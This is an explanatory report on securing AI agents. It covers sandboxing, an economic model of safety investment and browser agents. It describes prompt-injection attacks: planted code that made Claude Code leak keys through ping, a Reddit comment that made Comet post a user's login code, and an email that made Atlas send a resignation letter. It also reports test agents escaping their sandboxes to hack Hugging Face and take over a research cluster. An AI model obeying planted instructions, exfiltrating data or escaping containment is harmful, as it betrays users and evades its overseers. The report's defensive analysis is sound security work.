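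Coding suits a sandbox unusually well because much of the work happens in one folder and needs few outside connections. An email agent has to read private messages and write to other people, so a sandbox can't stop it from sending a private file by a permitted route. Preventing that would require checking what each message contains and who will receive it, which is the kind of control that reduces CaMeL's task performance.

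### Later changes and known flaws

Anthropic first offered the sandbox as a research preview that programmers running Claude Code on their own computers had to switch on with a command. It also published the sandbox's code so that other developers could add it to their own agents, much as the testers of the two agent products had wanted. On the same day it launched a web version of Claude Code, in which every session runs in a sandbox on a remote server. The keys to the user's code repository stay outside that sandbox. When the agent submits a change, a proxy checks that it is going to the permitted place before adding the key.

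Anthropic later added an auto mode, in which a model judges each action and the safer ones run without the user's approval. This also reduces approval fatigue, but the model's judgement is probabilistic, and Anthropic concedes that any such defence will miss some attacks. An action that the model wrongly approves can do much more damage if the sandbox is off.

In the post that gave the approval rate, Anthropic says that its engineers have put the most effort into containment, meaning sandboxes and other limits on what its agents can reach. Public statements about how effort is allocated are rare, and this one includes no number of engineers or hours. Anthropic adds that many of its most surprising security failures were also in containment. According to InfoQ's *Anthropic Details How It Contains Claude Across Web, Code, and Cowork* (2026), some of these failures involved outgoing routes that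 the company had deliberately allowed, and led it to revise its designs.

*Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026) describes a leak from Claude Code. An attacker hid an instruction in a code file, and Claude Code followed it by reading secret keys and running ping, a command that tests whether a server is reachable. Before ping contacts a server, the computer looks up the server's address, and that lookup carried the keys to the attacker. Claude Code required approval for many commands that could send data out, but its developers had mistakenly exempted ping. The GitHub assistant's list of allowed commands had failed for a similar reason. A limit on network connections applies whichever command the agent runs, but it must also cover address lookups to prevent this kind of leak.

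### Whether limits outside the model are enough

The ping leak is one of eleven real attacks that the paper examines. Its authors, who come from Google, Nvidia, several American universities and two security organisations, argue that developers should treat the model as untrusted, the way an operating system treats any program a user installs. The model may propose an action, but separate software should decide whether to allow it. They conclude that all eleven attacks exploited a failure to control where information could flow, and that in at least six, including the one on Claude Code, the agent also had more access than it needed.

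These researchers accept that outside controls take engineering effort and can make an agent slower or less useful. They also regard two of CaMeL's difficulties as unsolved research problems. One is turning a request in ordinary language into an exact policy. An employee can follow "Don't share anything sensitive", but software needs a definition of "sensitive" that fits the task. The other is tracking labels through a language model. If a model summarises ten emails, nobody can reliably tell which of them influenced a given sentence, so the summary must carry the restrictions of all ten. After a few such steps, nearly everything is restricted and the labels no longer help.

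Another objection is that a capable enough model will find a way around any boundary. In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing in separate sandboxes used a shared software-download service to communicate with each other and reach the open internet. They broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, and gained control of an OpenAI research cluster. No outside attacker was directing them. The researchers reply that OpenAI had applied the principles incompletely. The download service could make connections that the agents could not, and it let supposedly isolated agents leave data for one another.

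The explanation fits the incident, but it could fit almost any breach, since investigators can usually find a route that somebody forgot to close. It doesn't show that a company can find all such routes in advance. The researchers' stronger argument is that engineers can inspect an explicit rule and tighten it without undoing the protection it already gave, whereas retraining a model might weaken its existing protections.

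To see how far current products apply these principles, Pirch, Horlboge and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Securing AI Agents Like Operating Systems*, checked OpenClaw, a popular open-source assistant, and three similar agents for nine protections that operating systems use, such as sandboxing, network filtering and tamper-resistant logs. Each agent had only some of them, often in partial form. They then tried 16 kinds of attack on the agents, using recommended settings where possible. Some attacks didn't apply to agents that lacked the relevant feature.

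| Agent | Approach | Attacks that succeeded | Attacks that failed | Not applicable |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenClaw | Many features, easy to use | 16 | 0 | 0 |
| NemoClaw | Runs OpenClaw inside a protective container | 11 | 5 | 0 |
| IronClaw | Rebuilt with security as a main goal | 7 | 5 | 4 |
| Nanobot | Very small code base | 7 | 8 | 1 |

Sandboxing made the clearest difference. All five attacks that a sandbox should prevent worked against OpenClaw, which doesn't use one by default. One of the five worked against IronClaw, one against NemoClaw and none against Nanobot. Nanobot's sandbox is also off by default, but the researchers switched it on for the test. IronClaw avoided four attacks partly because it has fewer features, so it gained some of its security by being less useful.

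None of the four agents kept data from different tools apart. Whatever one tool returned went into a shared context, where it could influence the next tool call. CaMeL addresses this problem with its separate reader, and Pirch and colleagues think developers could solve it in these agents too, for example by giving each tool only the data it needs. The researchers didn't measure how many fewer tasks the agents would complete as a result. They also left out coding agents such as Claude Code, whose environments they consider more tightly controlled.

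A group of researchers from IBM, Google, Microsoft and other organisations accepts that a secure agent will be limited. In their summary, they say their designs deliberately prevent agents from "solving arbitrary tasks" (quoted in Willison, 2025, *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections*). They consider this trade-off worthwhile, and IBM's developers made a similar trade-off when they replaced flexible agents with fixed workflows.

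The AI Now Institute, a policy research organisation, doubts that limits of this kind are enough for the most sensitive work. Two of its researchers, Boyan Milanov and Heidy Khlaaf, tested agents built by Anthropic and OpenAI on an advertised use, checking unfamiliar code for security problems. Instructions planted in the code caused the agents to run the attacker's commands on the user's computer, despite the products' existing protections. The institute advises against using agents in cyber defence, national security and critical infrastructure. It expects organisations that restrict an agent's autonomy to reduce the risk but struggle to remove it, and it does not trust human approval to cover the remaining risk when people are busy or tired of prompts.

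The institute and the systems researchers agree that nobody can currently train a model to separate instructions from data reliably. They disagree about whether software around the model can make up for this. Milanov and Khlaaf's attack is good evidence that the protections in two leading companies' products were inadequate, but it did not test a design like CaMeL, in which planted text can't add a command to the plan. CaMeL's results come from simulated accounts where a leaked file harms nobody, so an operator of a power grid might reasonably refuse to rely on them.

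The institute's advice also applies well beyond power grids. It recommends against any agent that takes in untrusted data and can either run arbitrary code or access security-critical systems, which it says include the user's own computer and remote services. An office assistant that reads mail from strangers and can search the company's files would probably fit that description.

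## A model of who pays for safety in the AI supply chain

The company that sells an office assistant often buys the language model that runs it from another company. Nearly all of the 30 products in *The 2025 AI Agent Index* rely on OpenAI's GPT, Anthropic's Claude or Google's Gemini models. Either company can pay to make the assistant safer, and the other then gets part of the benefit. In *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment*, Nikita Tsoy of INSAIT, a research institute in Sofia, works out how much each would spend on safety if it cared only about profit.

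Tsoy's model has one provider, which sells access to its language model, and several competing product firms that build on it. In this model, competition generally makes product firms spend more on safety than would maximise the industry's total profit, while the provider may spend too little because it keeps only part of the gain. The model is theoretical and uses no data from real companies. It covers everyday failures, such as a travel agency's chatbot giving bad legal advice about a cancelled booking, but leaves out catastrophes.

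### Variables, profits and the order of moves

In this model, safety investment means buying data and training on it, so it is closer to a model-level defence than to a security boundary. The right-hand column below gives hypothetical values for an example with two product firms.

| Symbol | Meaning | Illustration |
|---|---|---|
| $m$ | Number of product firms | 2 |
| $M$ | Size of the market | 1,000,000 |
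| $\gamma$ | How similar the firms' products are, from 0 to 1 | 0.5 |
| $q_i$, $p_i$ | Firm $i$'s output per consumer, and its price | Result |
| $a_0$ | Cost of one unit of output without AI | 0.27 |
| $a + w$ | Cost of one unit with a perfectly trained model; $w$ is the provider's computing cost | 0.25 |
| $b$ | Added accident cost per unit before any extra safety training | 0.02 |
| $\beta$ | How quickly safety data reduces that cost | 1 |
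| $n$, $k_i$ | Safety data that the provider and firm $i$ buy | Result |
| $\rho$ | How well the provider's data suits the firms' tasks, from 0 to 1 | 0.5 |
| $\lambda_p$, $\lambda$ | Price of a unit of data for the provider and for a firm | 0.05 and 1 |
| $\phi$ | Provider's bargaining power, from 0 to 1 | 0.5 |

The provider earns access fees and pays for computing and safety data:

$$\Pi_p = \sum_i \text{fee}_i - wM\sum_i q_i - \lambda_p(n-1)$$

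The $-1$ is there because Tsoy counts the model's existing safety as a first, free unit of data. Each product firm earns its sales revenue and pays for production, accidents, access and its own data:

$$\Pi_i = Mq_i(p_i - c_i) - \text{fee}_i - \lambda k_i, \qquad c_i = a + \frac{b}{(k_i + n^{\rho})^{\beta}}$$

The sum $k_i + n^{\rho}$ is the total safety level of firm $i$'s product. Because $\rho$ is below 1, the provider's general-purpose data counts for less than data a firm collects for its own task. But a firm's data improves only its own product, while the provider's data improves every firm's. Accidents cost the product firm money through fines or a damaged reputation, but they cost the provider nothing directly.

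The provider moves first and chooses $n$. Each firm then bargains with the provider over the access fee, chooses its own $k_i$, and finally decides how much to produce. Consumer demand sets the price, $p_i = 1 - q_i - \gamma\sum_{j \neq i} q_j$, so a firm's price falls when it or a rival produces more.

### Why product firms spend more than their industry would like

Tsoy solves the game backwards, starting with production. He assumes that AI lowers costs only modestly and that accident costs are small, so no firm can use the technology to drive out its rivals. Each firm then produces approximately

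$$q^* = \frac{1 - a - w}{2 + \gamma(m-1)}$$

which is 0.3 in the illustration. The next step is to find how much profit a firm loses when its cost per unit rises. Tsoy calls this sensitivity $A$:

$$A = \frac{2(2 + \gamma(m-2))Mq^*}{(2-\gamma)(2+\gamma(m-1))}$$

Here $A$ is 320,000, so a firm that cuts its unit cost by 0.001 gains 320. To choose its safety data, the firm minimises the sum of its accident losses and its data bill, $Ab/(k+n^{\rho})^{\beta} + \lambda k$. It keeps buying until the last unit of data saves exactly what it costs, which gives

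$$k + n^{\rho} = \left(\frac{\beta b A}{\lambda}\right)^{1/(1+\beta)}$$

In the illustration this is the square root of 6,400, so each firm wants a total safety level of 80. It buys whatever the provider's data doesn't already contribute. If the data alone brings the level above 80, the firm buys nothing.

A manager of the whole industry would do a different sum. When one firm cuts its cost and gains 320, it takes some customers from its rival, which loses 80. The industry therefore gains only 240. Consumers, meanwhile, gain 180 from lower prices and higher output. Tsoy adds this to industry profit to get what he calls market welfare, which rises by 420. Replacing $A$ in the formula with the industry's and the public's versions gives the other two safety levels:

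$$A^{\text{ind}} = \frac{2Mq^*}{2+\gamma(m-1)}, \qquad A^{\text{mw}} = \frac{(3+\gamma(m-1))Mq^*}{2+\gamma(m-1)}$$

| Whose gain the investment maximises | Provider's data | Its contribution to safety | Each firm's data | Total safety level |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Each company's own | 100 | 10 | 70 | 80 |
| The industry's | 400 | 20 | 49 | 69 |
| The industry's and consumers' together | 400 | 20 | 72 | 92 |

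Competition pushes the two firms above the level that is best for their industry, because each ignores the sales it takes from the other. They still stay below the level that maximises market welfare. With $m$ firms, they exceed that level only if $\gamma^2(m-1) + \gamma > 2$. This is impossible with two firms, because $\gamma$ is below 1, but with ten firms it happens once $\gamma$ exceeds about 0.42.

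In the model, adding product firms can make products less safe, because each firm earns less and so has less to gain from a lower accident cost. With eleven product firms instead of two, the total safety level in the illustration falls from 80 to about 53, and the provider buys all of the data.

### Why the provider spends too little

The provider profits from safety only through its fees. A safer model saves the firms money, and bargaining gives the provider a share of the saving. With a flat subscription and equal bargaining power, that share is half.

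Suppose the provider in the illustration considers buying 400 units of data instead of 100. The extra 300 units cost it 15. Each firm can then buy 10 fewer units of its own, so the two firms save 20 between them and the industry is better off by 5. But the provider can raise its fees by only 10 in total, so it would lose 5 and stays at 100. Together, the firms would be willing to cover the difference, but each negotiates its own fee separately. If the provider charges by usage instead, it buys only about 88 units, because a usage fee makes each extra unit of output more expensive for the firms, which lowers the profit the two sides can share.

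The firms make up the provider's shortfall and still reach 80, so these products are no less safe, but the total cost is higher. The shortfall lowers safety only where the firms have stopped buying data themselves, as in the version with eleven firms.

The model leaves out companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, which sell access to their AI models and also sell agents that compete with their customers' products. These companies bear the accident costs of their own agents directly, so they have more reason to invest in safety than the provider in the model does.

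### What regulation would change

Tsoy examines several interventions, and the illustration shows that they act on different parts of the problem.

A minimum safety level for finished products has no effect below 80. A minimum of 92 would make each firm buy about 12 more units of data, which would raise market welfare and lower industry profit. If the minimum were much stricter, firms might give up using AI.

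If a regulator instead set a minimum of 400 units of data for the provider's model, each firm would cut its own purchases from 70 to 60. The products would be as safe as before, and the industry would save 5. Only a minimum above 6,400 units would make the finished products safer, and a provider facing very strict rules might leave the market.

Higher fines for accidents raise $b$. A 20 per cent increase would raise the total safety level by nearly 10 per cent but reduce everyone's profits. Subsidies for the firms' data also raise the total, but the regulator has to pay for them. A subsidy that halved the provider's data price would raise its purchases to 400 units, but again the products would be no safer as long as the firms still buy their own data.

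Making the provider liable may not increase investment in safety. If a regulator only moves part of the firms' existing liability to the provider, the provider passes it back through higher fees and investment stays the same. New liability increases investment if training can remove most of the added accident cost. If it can't, investment may fall, because the provider and the firms all earn less from AI and so have less to gain from making it safer.

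In Tsoy's model, minimum safety standards never reduce total safety. He notes that weak regulation could backfire in an earlier model by Laufer and colleagues, which had a single product firm and a different cost formula. The direction of the effect therefore depends on modelling choices that nobody has checked against real markets. Tsoy also assumes perfect enforcement, which would be difficult for agents because they can behave differently on two runs of the same test.

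### How well the model fits agent security

Tsoy assumes that more safety training never makes a product less useful. That assumption is reasonable for the errors he has in mind, but CaMeL completed fewer tasks than an undefended agent, and developers at IBM gave up flexibility to make their agents safer. The model therefore omits one reason a firm might underinvest in safety, which is that it would lose customers by limiting its agent.

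Another weak point is the accident formula's assumption that accidents fall steadily as training data grows. Attackers who rewrite their planted instructions have defeated defences that stopped every earlier version, so a firm may buy a great deal of data and still be exposed to the next attack. The formula does have the same shape as one that the economists Gordon and Loeb proposed in 2002 for the risk of security breaches, which is some reason to apply it to security.

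The model also assumes that the firm pays for its accidents, but when an office agent sends a salary file to a stranger, much of the harm falls on colleagues who did not buy the agent. In an appendix, Tsoy adds harm to consumers that no fine covers, and the same algebra applies to people outside the sale. If that harm is as large as the firm's own accident cost, and training reduces it at the same rate, the best total safety level in the illustration rises from 92 to 120, while the firms still choose 80.

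Outside harm can also be a reason to invest less in safety. A safer product costs less to supply and so sells more, but every unit sold still carries the harm that training can't remove. If the remaining harm is large, society may be better off with fewer sales. This might be true of prompt injection when developers rely on training alone.

Anderson argued in *Why Information Security is Hard*, a 2001 University of Cambridge paper, that insecurity comes at least as much from bad incentives as from bad technology. He compared fraud at cash machines in several countries. When a bank disputed a customer's complaint, the bank had to prove the customer wrong in the United States, while the customer had to prove the bank wrong in Britain, Norway and the Netherlands. This was almost impossible for customers, so the banks grew careless and fraud became epidemic. American banks suffered much less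 fraud while spending less on security, because they spent the money more effectively. Tsoy's formula can't represent this difference because it assumes that every unit of a firm's data is equally effective. The comparison also suggests that a company's budget can be a poor measure of its security.

Anderson's other example is closer to the salary file. Attackers had taken over large numbers of poorly protected home computers and used them to flood well-known websites with traffic. The economist Hal Varian observed that the owner of a computer might pay $100 for software to protect it, but not even $1 to stop it from attacking Amazon. He proposed making the operators of the networks where the traffic originated liable for the damage.

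### Whether buyers can tell a safe agent from an unsafe one

Buyers in Tsoy's main model respond to prices but not to safety. If real buyers preferred safer agents and could recognise them, firms would have another reason to invest in safety.

Akerlof (1970), in *The Market for "Lemons"*, showed what can happen when buyers can't judge quality. In his example, the quality of used cars is spread evenly between 0 and 2. Owners know the quality of their cars and value them at that amount, while buyers would value the same cars at one and a half times as much, so every car should be sold. But at a price of 1, only owners of cars worth 1 or less will sell, so the average quality on offer is 0.5 and a buyer will pay no more than 0.75. At 0.75, owners of the better remaining cars withdraw them too, and the average falls again. The same happens at any price, so nobody trades.

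Software markets rarely collapse so completely. Akerlof's more general point is that when buyers judge each product by the average quality on the market, most of the reward for good quality goes to sellers as a group. A company that pays for a better agent improves the reputation of agents in general and recovers little of what it spent.

Agent developers publish little that buyers can use to judge safety. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* recorded what was public about its 30 products at the end of 2025, including eight items on safety for each. Of those 240 entries, 135 were empty. The share of empty entries was highest for agents sold to businesses, at 66 per cent, and lowest for chat products, at 44 per cent.

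| Information about the product | Products out of 30 |
|---|---|
| Results of the developer's own safety tests | 5 |
| Testing by an outside party | 3 |
| A safety report on the agent itself, beyond its underlying model | 4 |
| Scores on capability benchmarks | 9 |
| A bug bounty or a way to report vulnerabilities | 18 |

*The AI Agent Index* (Casper, Bailey et al., 2025), the first edition of the index, had already found ample information about capabilities and little about safety. The later edition used different selection rules, so the two can't show a trend. The later figures also show a smaller gap between capability and safety reporting than the researchers suggest, since only nine developers published capability scores. The larger difference is probably that a buyer can try out an agent's abilities in an afternoon but not its resistance to attack.

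A developer with an empty entry may still have done testing. The researchers used public information and asked every company for corrections, but only four gave substantive replies. Even so, the amount of information varied widely between developers, from all eight safety items for Claude Code to one for the agents from Moonshot AI and Manus.

Agents also differ from Akerlof's cars because the seller of an agent may not know its quality either. The teams behind the two products that IBM's researchers attacked seem to have believed their protections worked. Better disclosure wouldn't have helped their customers much unless somebody had tested the products first.

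Companies usually offer certificates as evidence of security, and only 5 of the 30 products had no documented compliance standard. These standards mostly cover how a company handles data and include little about how its agent behaves under attack. HubSpot, which sells agents for marketing and customer service, said an outside firm had penetration-tested its product, but it published neither the method nor the results.

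Anderson distrusted evaluations that the seller pays for. Under the American Orange Book scheme, the government tested products that it would rely on. Under later schemes, the vendor chose and paid a commercial laboratory, so it could shop around for the most lenient one. Anderson had been involved in about half a dozen disputes over such evaluations, and he thought the scheme had failed in all of them. People tend to call in an expert when something has gone wrong, so his cases were probably worse than average, but vendors still had a clear incentive to choose a lenient laboratory.

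### Whether insecurity holds back sales

Hayum and colleagues consider security the main barrier to using agents. NIST, the American standards institute, has been less consistent. Its centre CAISI (2026) wrote only that the risks "may" curb adoption in its request for advice on agent security, but NIST wrote that security challenges "hinder adoption today" when it announced the request.

*Accelerating AI Agent Adoption Through Improved Security*, a May 2026 brief by Crovitz, Salvador and Mahmood from the America First Policy Institute, quotes that phrase as a remark about US government agencies, but the sentence in the announcement is about AI agents in general. The brief also mentions the Department of Labor's chief AI officer, who said that agents need stronger security than other AI tools. It attributes some of the delay in government to a risk-averse culture.

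Crovitz and colleagues write that many private companies have delayed or abandoned agent projects for lack of reliable security standards. Their source is a blog post by Cisco, which sells security products. The think tank wants faster adoption and proposes federal standards to achieve it. Its claims may well be right, but they concern why organisations hesitate, and none documents a sale that an insecure product lost to a secure one.

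If buyers fear attacks but can't tell which agents are secure, they will distrust all of them, and careful developers will lose sales along with careless ones. Insecurity could then hold back the whole market even though no single company would gain much by paying to fix it. A large customer could change this by testing agents itself and buying only those that pass, much as the American government did under the Orange Book, so that a developer could win that customer's contract by being secure.

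Developers may also have a commercial reason to delay security. Anderson argued that an early lead can be decisive in markets where a product becomes more valuable as more people use it and switching is expensive. He summed up the resulting strategy as "we'll ship it on Tuesday and get it right by version 3" and considered it perfectly rational. Strict security can even make a platform lose its lead, because it makes work harder for the outside programmers whose applications attract users. The companies that launched browser agents before anyone had solved prompt injection may have reasoned this way.

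It is less clear whether an early lead in agents lasts. Twenty of the 30 products in the index support the Model Context Protocol, a shared standard for connecting agents to tools, and nine let customers choose between models from different providers. A customer who has connected a calendar and a sales database through a shared standard should find it easier to switch agents, which makes rushing out an insecure agent less profitable.

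## Browser agents released before prompt injection was solved

Perplexity, OpenAI and Google each knew about prompt injection but put an agent into a web browser before the problem was solved. Perplexity, an AI search company, released its Comet browser in July 2025. OpenAI released ChatGPT Atlas in October, and in December Google was still preparing a wide release of its Chrome agent.

### Why a logged-in browser is a special case

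When the employee with the email agent signs in to her mail, her browser stores a cookie, a small piece of data that identifies her on later visits. It does the same when she signs in to her bank or her company's file store. A forum page in the next tab can't use any of these accounts because browsers enforce the same-origin policy, which stops one site's code from reading another site's pages.

A browser agent can get around the same-origin policy, which stops code on one site from reading data on another. Suppose a user asks the agent to summarise a forum page, and a comment contains a hidden instruction to open her mail and copy a message into a reply. If the agent obeys, it opens her mail with her cookies, and the browser treats this as her own visit. The policy doesn't block this because no code from the forum touches her mail. Security engineers call a program tricked in this way a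 confused deputy, because it uses its legitimate authority on behalf of someone who has none.

*What It Is, Not What It Says* (Iqbal, 2026) explains why two other protections also fail. Websites strip code out of what visitors post, but a planted instruction is ordinary text, so it passes through. Browsers also rely on there being a person behind each action who might notice a strange web address or refuse a request. In a test Iqbal cites, researchers asked Comet to buy a watch from a fake Walmart shop. In some runs, Comet filled in the saved address and card details and completed the purchase without asking.

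An attacker can place a prompt injection on a website they don't own. Advertisers and other third parties supply material on 92 per cent of web pages, according to Iqbal, and anyone can post a comment or a review.

### Perplexity and Comet

Perplexity had evidence of the problem three months before release. In April 2025 it hired the security firm Trail of Bits to attack Comet. The firm's *Using threat modeling and prompt injection to audit Comet* (2026) describes several attacks that began when a user asked the assistant to summarise a page the attacker controlled. Each sent the user's Gmail messages to the attacker. The testers disguised their instructions, for example as steps for summarising the page or as a security check. One attack worked only because it contained spelling mistakes, and when the testers corrected them, the agent recognised the fraud. Perplexity's security lead said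 the audit helped the company close the gaps before launch.

Perplexity first released Comet to subscribers on an expensive plan and people on a waiting list. On 25 July, Artem Chaikin of Brave, which makes a rival browser and was building its own agent, found that the same kind of attack still worked. Chaikin and Sahib's *Agentic Browser Security* explains that Comet passed the text of a page to the model without separating it from the user's request. In their demonstration, a user asked for a summary of a Reddit discussion that contained a hidden instruction. Without any further action by the user, the assistant found the user's email address, requested a login code for their Perplexity account, read the code in Gmail and posted both the address and the code as a public reply. An attacker could then have taken over the account.

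Perplexity issued a first fix within two days, and Brave found it incomplete a day later. Another test on 13 August suggested that the flaw was gone, so Brave published its report on 20 August. Later testing showed that Perplexity still hadn't fully blocked the attack.

Brave reported a second flaw on 1 October. If a user took a screenshot of a page and asked about it, Comet could follow instructions in text too faint for the user to notice. After finding a similar flaw in another browser, Fellou, Chaikin and Sahib concluded in *Unseeable prompt injections in screenshots* that the problem affected AI browsers in general. Perplexity made Comet free to everyone on 2 October, according to the marketing news site PPC Land, one day after Brave's report.

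Other testers found more flaws that autumn. ActiveFence's *Perplexing* (2025) showed that hidden text could make Comet display phishing links, and Perplexity later raised its assessment of the flaw's severity. In *Prompt Injection in AI Browsers*, the security specialist Bruce Schneier (2025) cites a test in which Comet got data from a user's calendar and email past Perplexity's checks by encoding it before sending it out.

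It is unclear which protections Comet had at launch. By December 2025, according to a summary by the security vendor Evoke Security (2025), it asked for confirmation before sending an email, changing a calendar or placing an order, and warned users about suspicious content. Perplexity had also introduced BrowseSafe, a detector for planted instructions. In Brave's Reddit attack that summer, Comet had read private mail and posted in public without asking for confirmation.

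### OpenAI and Atlas

OpenAI released Atlas for Mac computers on 21 October 2025, with agent mode as a preview for paying users. According to OpenAI's *Introducing ChatGPT Atlas* (2025), the agent could not run code in the browser, download files, install extensions or reach other programs on the computer. It was supposed to pause on sensitive sites, such as banks, unless the user was watching. Users could also run it in a logged-out mode, without access to their accounts. Sahib's *Prompt injections in agentic browsers* says that OpenAI adopted several of Brave's recommendations.

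OpenAI had tested the agent for thousands of hours but told users that its safeguards would not stop every attack. Axios' *What to know about Atlas, OpenAI's new web browser* (2025) reported that Atlas displayed a similar warning in agent mode. A day after the launch, OpenAI's head of information security, Dane Stuckey, called prompt injection "a frontier, unsolved security problem".

Willison (2025), in *Dane Stuckey (OpenAI CISO) on prompt injection risks for ChatGPT Atlas*, welcomed this candour and thought the logged-out mode "very smart", but objected that OpenAI was leaving users to judge when it was safe to let the agent into their accounts. He also tried Watch Mode, which was meant to pause the agent, on GitHub and a banking site, but Atlas carried on after he switched to another program. Within two days of the launch, Fortune (2025) reported attacks that users had demonstrated, including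 one in which buttons secretly copied text to the clipboard.

OpenAI's *Continuously hardening ChatGPT Atlas against prompt injection attacks* (December 2025) describes how the company searched for such attacks by training a model to attack the agent and rewarding it when it succeeded. The attacking model writes an instruction to plant, tests it in a simulation, and revises it after seeing the agent's actions and its reasoning, which OpenAI hides from outsiders. One resulting attack planted an instruction in an email in the user's inbox. When the user asked for an out-of-office reply, the agent instead sent the chief executive a resignation letter in the user's name. OpenAI retrained the agent against the attacks it had found and gave all Atlas users the new model. It published no attack success rates from before or after the retraining, so outsiders can't tell how much it helped.

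The same post advises users not to give broad orders such as reviewing their email and doing whatever is needed. Two months later, OpenAI's *ChatGPT Atlas* release notes said the agent had become more persistent at tedious jobs such as going through hundreds of emails. This exposes the agent to hundreds of messages that strangers could have written, even if the job is well defined.

OpenAI closed Atlas after less than ten months. In July 2026 it scheduled the shutdown for 9 August and moved the agent into a ChatGPT desktop program and a Chrome extension. The Next Web's *OpenAI is killing its ChatGPT Atlas browser* (2026) attributes the decision to the company's effort to cut side projects and compete with Anthropic, not to security. OpenAI's *Evolving Atlas into ChatGPT for browser-based agentic work* presents downloads as an improvement in the replacement, although OpenAI had listed the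 agent's inability to download files among its safeguards when it launched Atlas. The company may have added other protections in the meantime.

### Google and the agent in Chrome

Gülen (2025) reported in *Google details security guardrails for Chrome’s new AI agents* that Google previewed its agent in September 2025 and planned a wider release in the months after December. Google Cloud later described employees using the agent, by then called auto browse. Before the wide release, Nathan Parker of Chrome's security team published a more detailed account of the agent's protections than OpenAI gave when it launched Atlas.

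*Architecting Security for Agentic Capabilities in Chrome* (Parker, 2025) assumes that the model planning the agent's actions is vulnerable to prompt injection because it reads web pages. Suppose a user asks the agent to buy a T-shirt, and an instruction planted in a customer review makes the planning model propose opening her email. A second model, the User Alignment Critic, checks the proposed action against her request and can reject it. The critic sees a description of the action but not the page, so the text of the review can't influence it directly. Google based the critic partly on CaMeL.

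Chrome also limits the agent to sites relevant to the task. An advert from an unrelated site that sits in its own frame never reaches the model. In the full design, Chrome keeps one list of sites the agent may read and another of sites where it may also click and type. The first version had only the second list, so the agent could act on any site it was allowed to read. Parker explained that it was hard to get the balance right before seeing how the limits affected people's tasks.

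Iqbal argues that this method has a gap. Chrome can hide an advert that arrives in a separate frame, but an advertiser's script can write text directly into the shop's page, and the browser treats that text as the shop's own. On 1,270 real pages, browsers' standard method attributed 58.7 per cent of third-party elements to the site. Iqbal didn't test an attack on Chrome's agent, and the critic might still catch an instruction that got through this way.

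Limiting which sites the agent can use also helps little when the attack and its target are on the same site, as when the agent answers email. The main protections left are then the critic, a request for confirmation before the agent sends anything, and a classifier that checks each page for planted instructions.

### Which protections limit the agent

The three companies combined security boundaries with model-level defences and other checks that depend on a model's judgement.

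| Protection | Product | What it depends on | What the user gives up |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logged-out mode | Atlas | The agent has no access to the user's accounts | Any task that needs an account |
| No downloads, extensions or running code | Atlas | The agent lacks these functions | Tasks that involve files or programs |
| Pausing unless the user watches | Atlas | Atlas recognising the site as sensitive | Unattended work on those sites |
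| Confirmation before visiting banking or medical sites | Chrome | A fixed list of sites | Some speed |
| Confirmation before buying or sending | All three | In Chrome, partly a model's judgement | Some speed |
| Limits on sites | Chrome | The browser enforces the list, but a model helps choose the sites | Sites wrongly left off the list |
| Critic | Chrome | A second model that doesn't read the page | Actions wrongly rejected |
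| Detector for planted text | Comet and Chrome | A model trained to recognise attacks | Harmless pages wrongly blocked |
| Training against known attacks | Atlas and Chrome | The agent's own model | Little that users would notice |

Logged-out mode protects the user's accounts best because planted text can't make the agent open an inbox it isn't logged in to. But it also removes much of the reason to have an agent in one's own browser, and OpenAI made it optional. Confirmation requests leave the agent more useful, but Parker writes only that Chrome's agent "will try to pause" before a purchase or a message, a weaker promise than the fixed list of banking and medical sites.

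### Measured attack rates

OpenAI and Google gave no attack success rates for their products in these accounts. The best recent measurements, from two papers published in October 2026, are of research set-ups rather than Comet, Atlas or Chrome's agent.

Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026), several of whom work at Perplexity, built the 32,187 test pages in *BrowseSafe++* from instructions planted in pages that a working browser agent had read between September 2025 and September 2026. They kept each instruction unchanged but rewrote the rest of the page to protect privacy. They then ran agents on ordinary tasks in a sandbox with invented messages and files, and checked whether each agent did what the attacker wanted.

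In their original form, the instructions succeeded on only a few per cent of tasks. When an attack failed, software examined what the agent had done, rewrote the instruction and tried again. Attacks then succeeded 78.79 per cent of the time on average across the agents and 95.41 per cent in the worst case. The low initial rate suggests that most attacks now on the web are crude, but the later rates show that this gives little protection against an attacker who can keep trying. The products' confirmations and other checks might have stopped some of these attacks.

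Detectors also raise false alarms. GPT-6 Astra, the best of the general-purpose models when asked to look for planted instructions, wrongly flagged about 14 to 15 per cent of clean pages. At that rate, an agent that opened 20 clean pages would trigger about three false alarms. A small detector that Chen and colleagues trained for the purpose wrongly flagged between 1 and 7 per cent, depending on how it received the page. They trained and tested it on pages from the same collection, which probably helped. Some models detected a planted instruction when asked to look for one but followed the same instruction while doing a task.

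Iqbal added attacks to 1,091 real web pages and counted how many influenced an agent's plan. With a conventional planner, 73.1 per cent of the attacks influenced the plan. With Iqbal's own design, which shows the model one element of the page at a time, the figure was 12.8 per cent, and the agent still had to ask the user before acting on any of them. The design disrupted 3.7 per cent of tasks. Iqbal tested only attacks confined to a single page, so the results don't cover attacks that lead an agent from one site to another.

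### Whether real use reveals attacks that testing misses

The companies argue that they can't make these products safe through laboratory work alone. OpenAI describes security as putting pressure on real systems and fixing what fails. It can watch for attacks across all its users, reproduce them internally and train the agent to resist them. Willison accepts that this is an advantage, because a new attack may work only briefly before OpenAI blocks it.

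Chen and colleagues' work is good evidence for this argument. They had to expand the earlier BrowseSafe list of attack types to include fake policy updates, fake verification requests and attempts to override the user's preferences, because these were common on live websites. In about a quarter of their test pages, the planted instruction was in a different language from the page, which someone writing test cases in English might not think to try.

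However, the most serious flaws in Comet could be found without a public release. Trail of Bits had stolen Gmail messages through a summary request in April 2025, and Brave did much the same in July. OpenAI's automated attacker also found methods that had not appeared in the company's human testing or in outside reports, and OpenAI presents this as a way to find attacks before criminals do. Real use tends to reveal the attacks people are currently attempting, which Chen and colleagues found rarely work until someone improves them.

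Learning from users also exposes some of them to attacks before the company has a defence. A limited release can expose fewer users while still showing how people use the product. Perplexity and Google began with limited releases, and OpenAI restricted agent mode to paying users. The value of learning from users is therefore a better argument for starting small than for opening a product to everyone while known flaws remain.

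### Whether competition brought the products out early

The order of release fits the claim that competition hurried these companies. Perplexity, the smallest, released its browser agent first, and OpenAI followed with Atlas. *OpenAI launches AI browser Atlas* (2025), a Reuters report carried by The Express Tribune, described Atlas as an attempt to weaken Chrome's hold on the market. Google, which already led that market, released last. It had less to gain than its challengers from being early and, because billions of people use Chrome, more to lose from a public failure.

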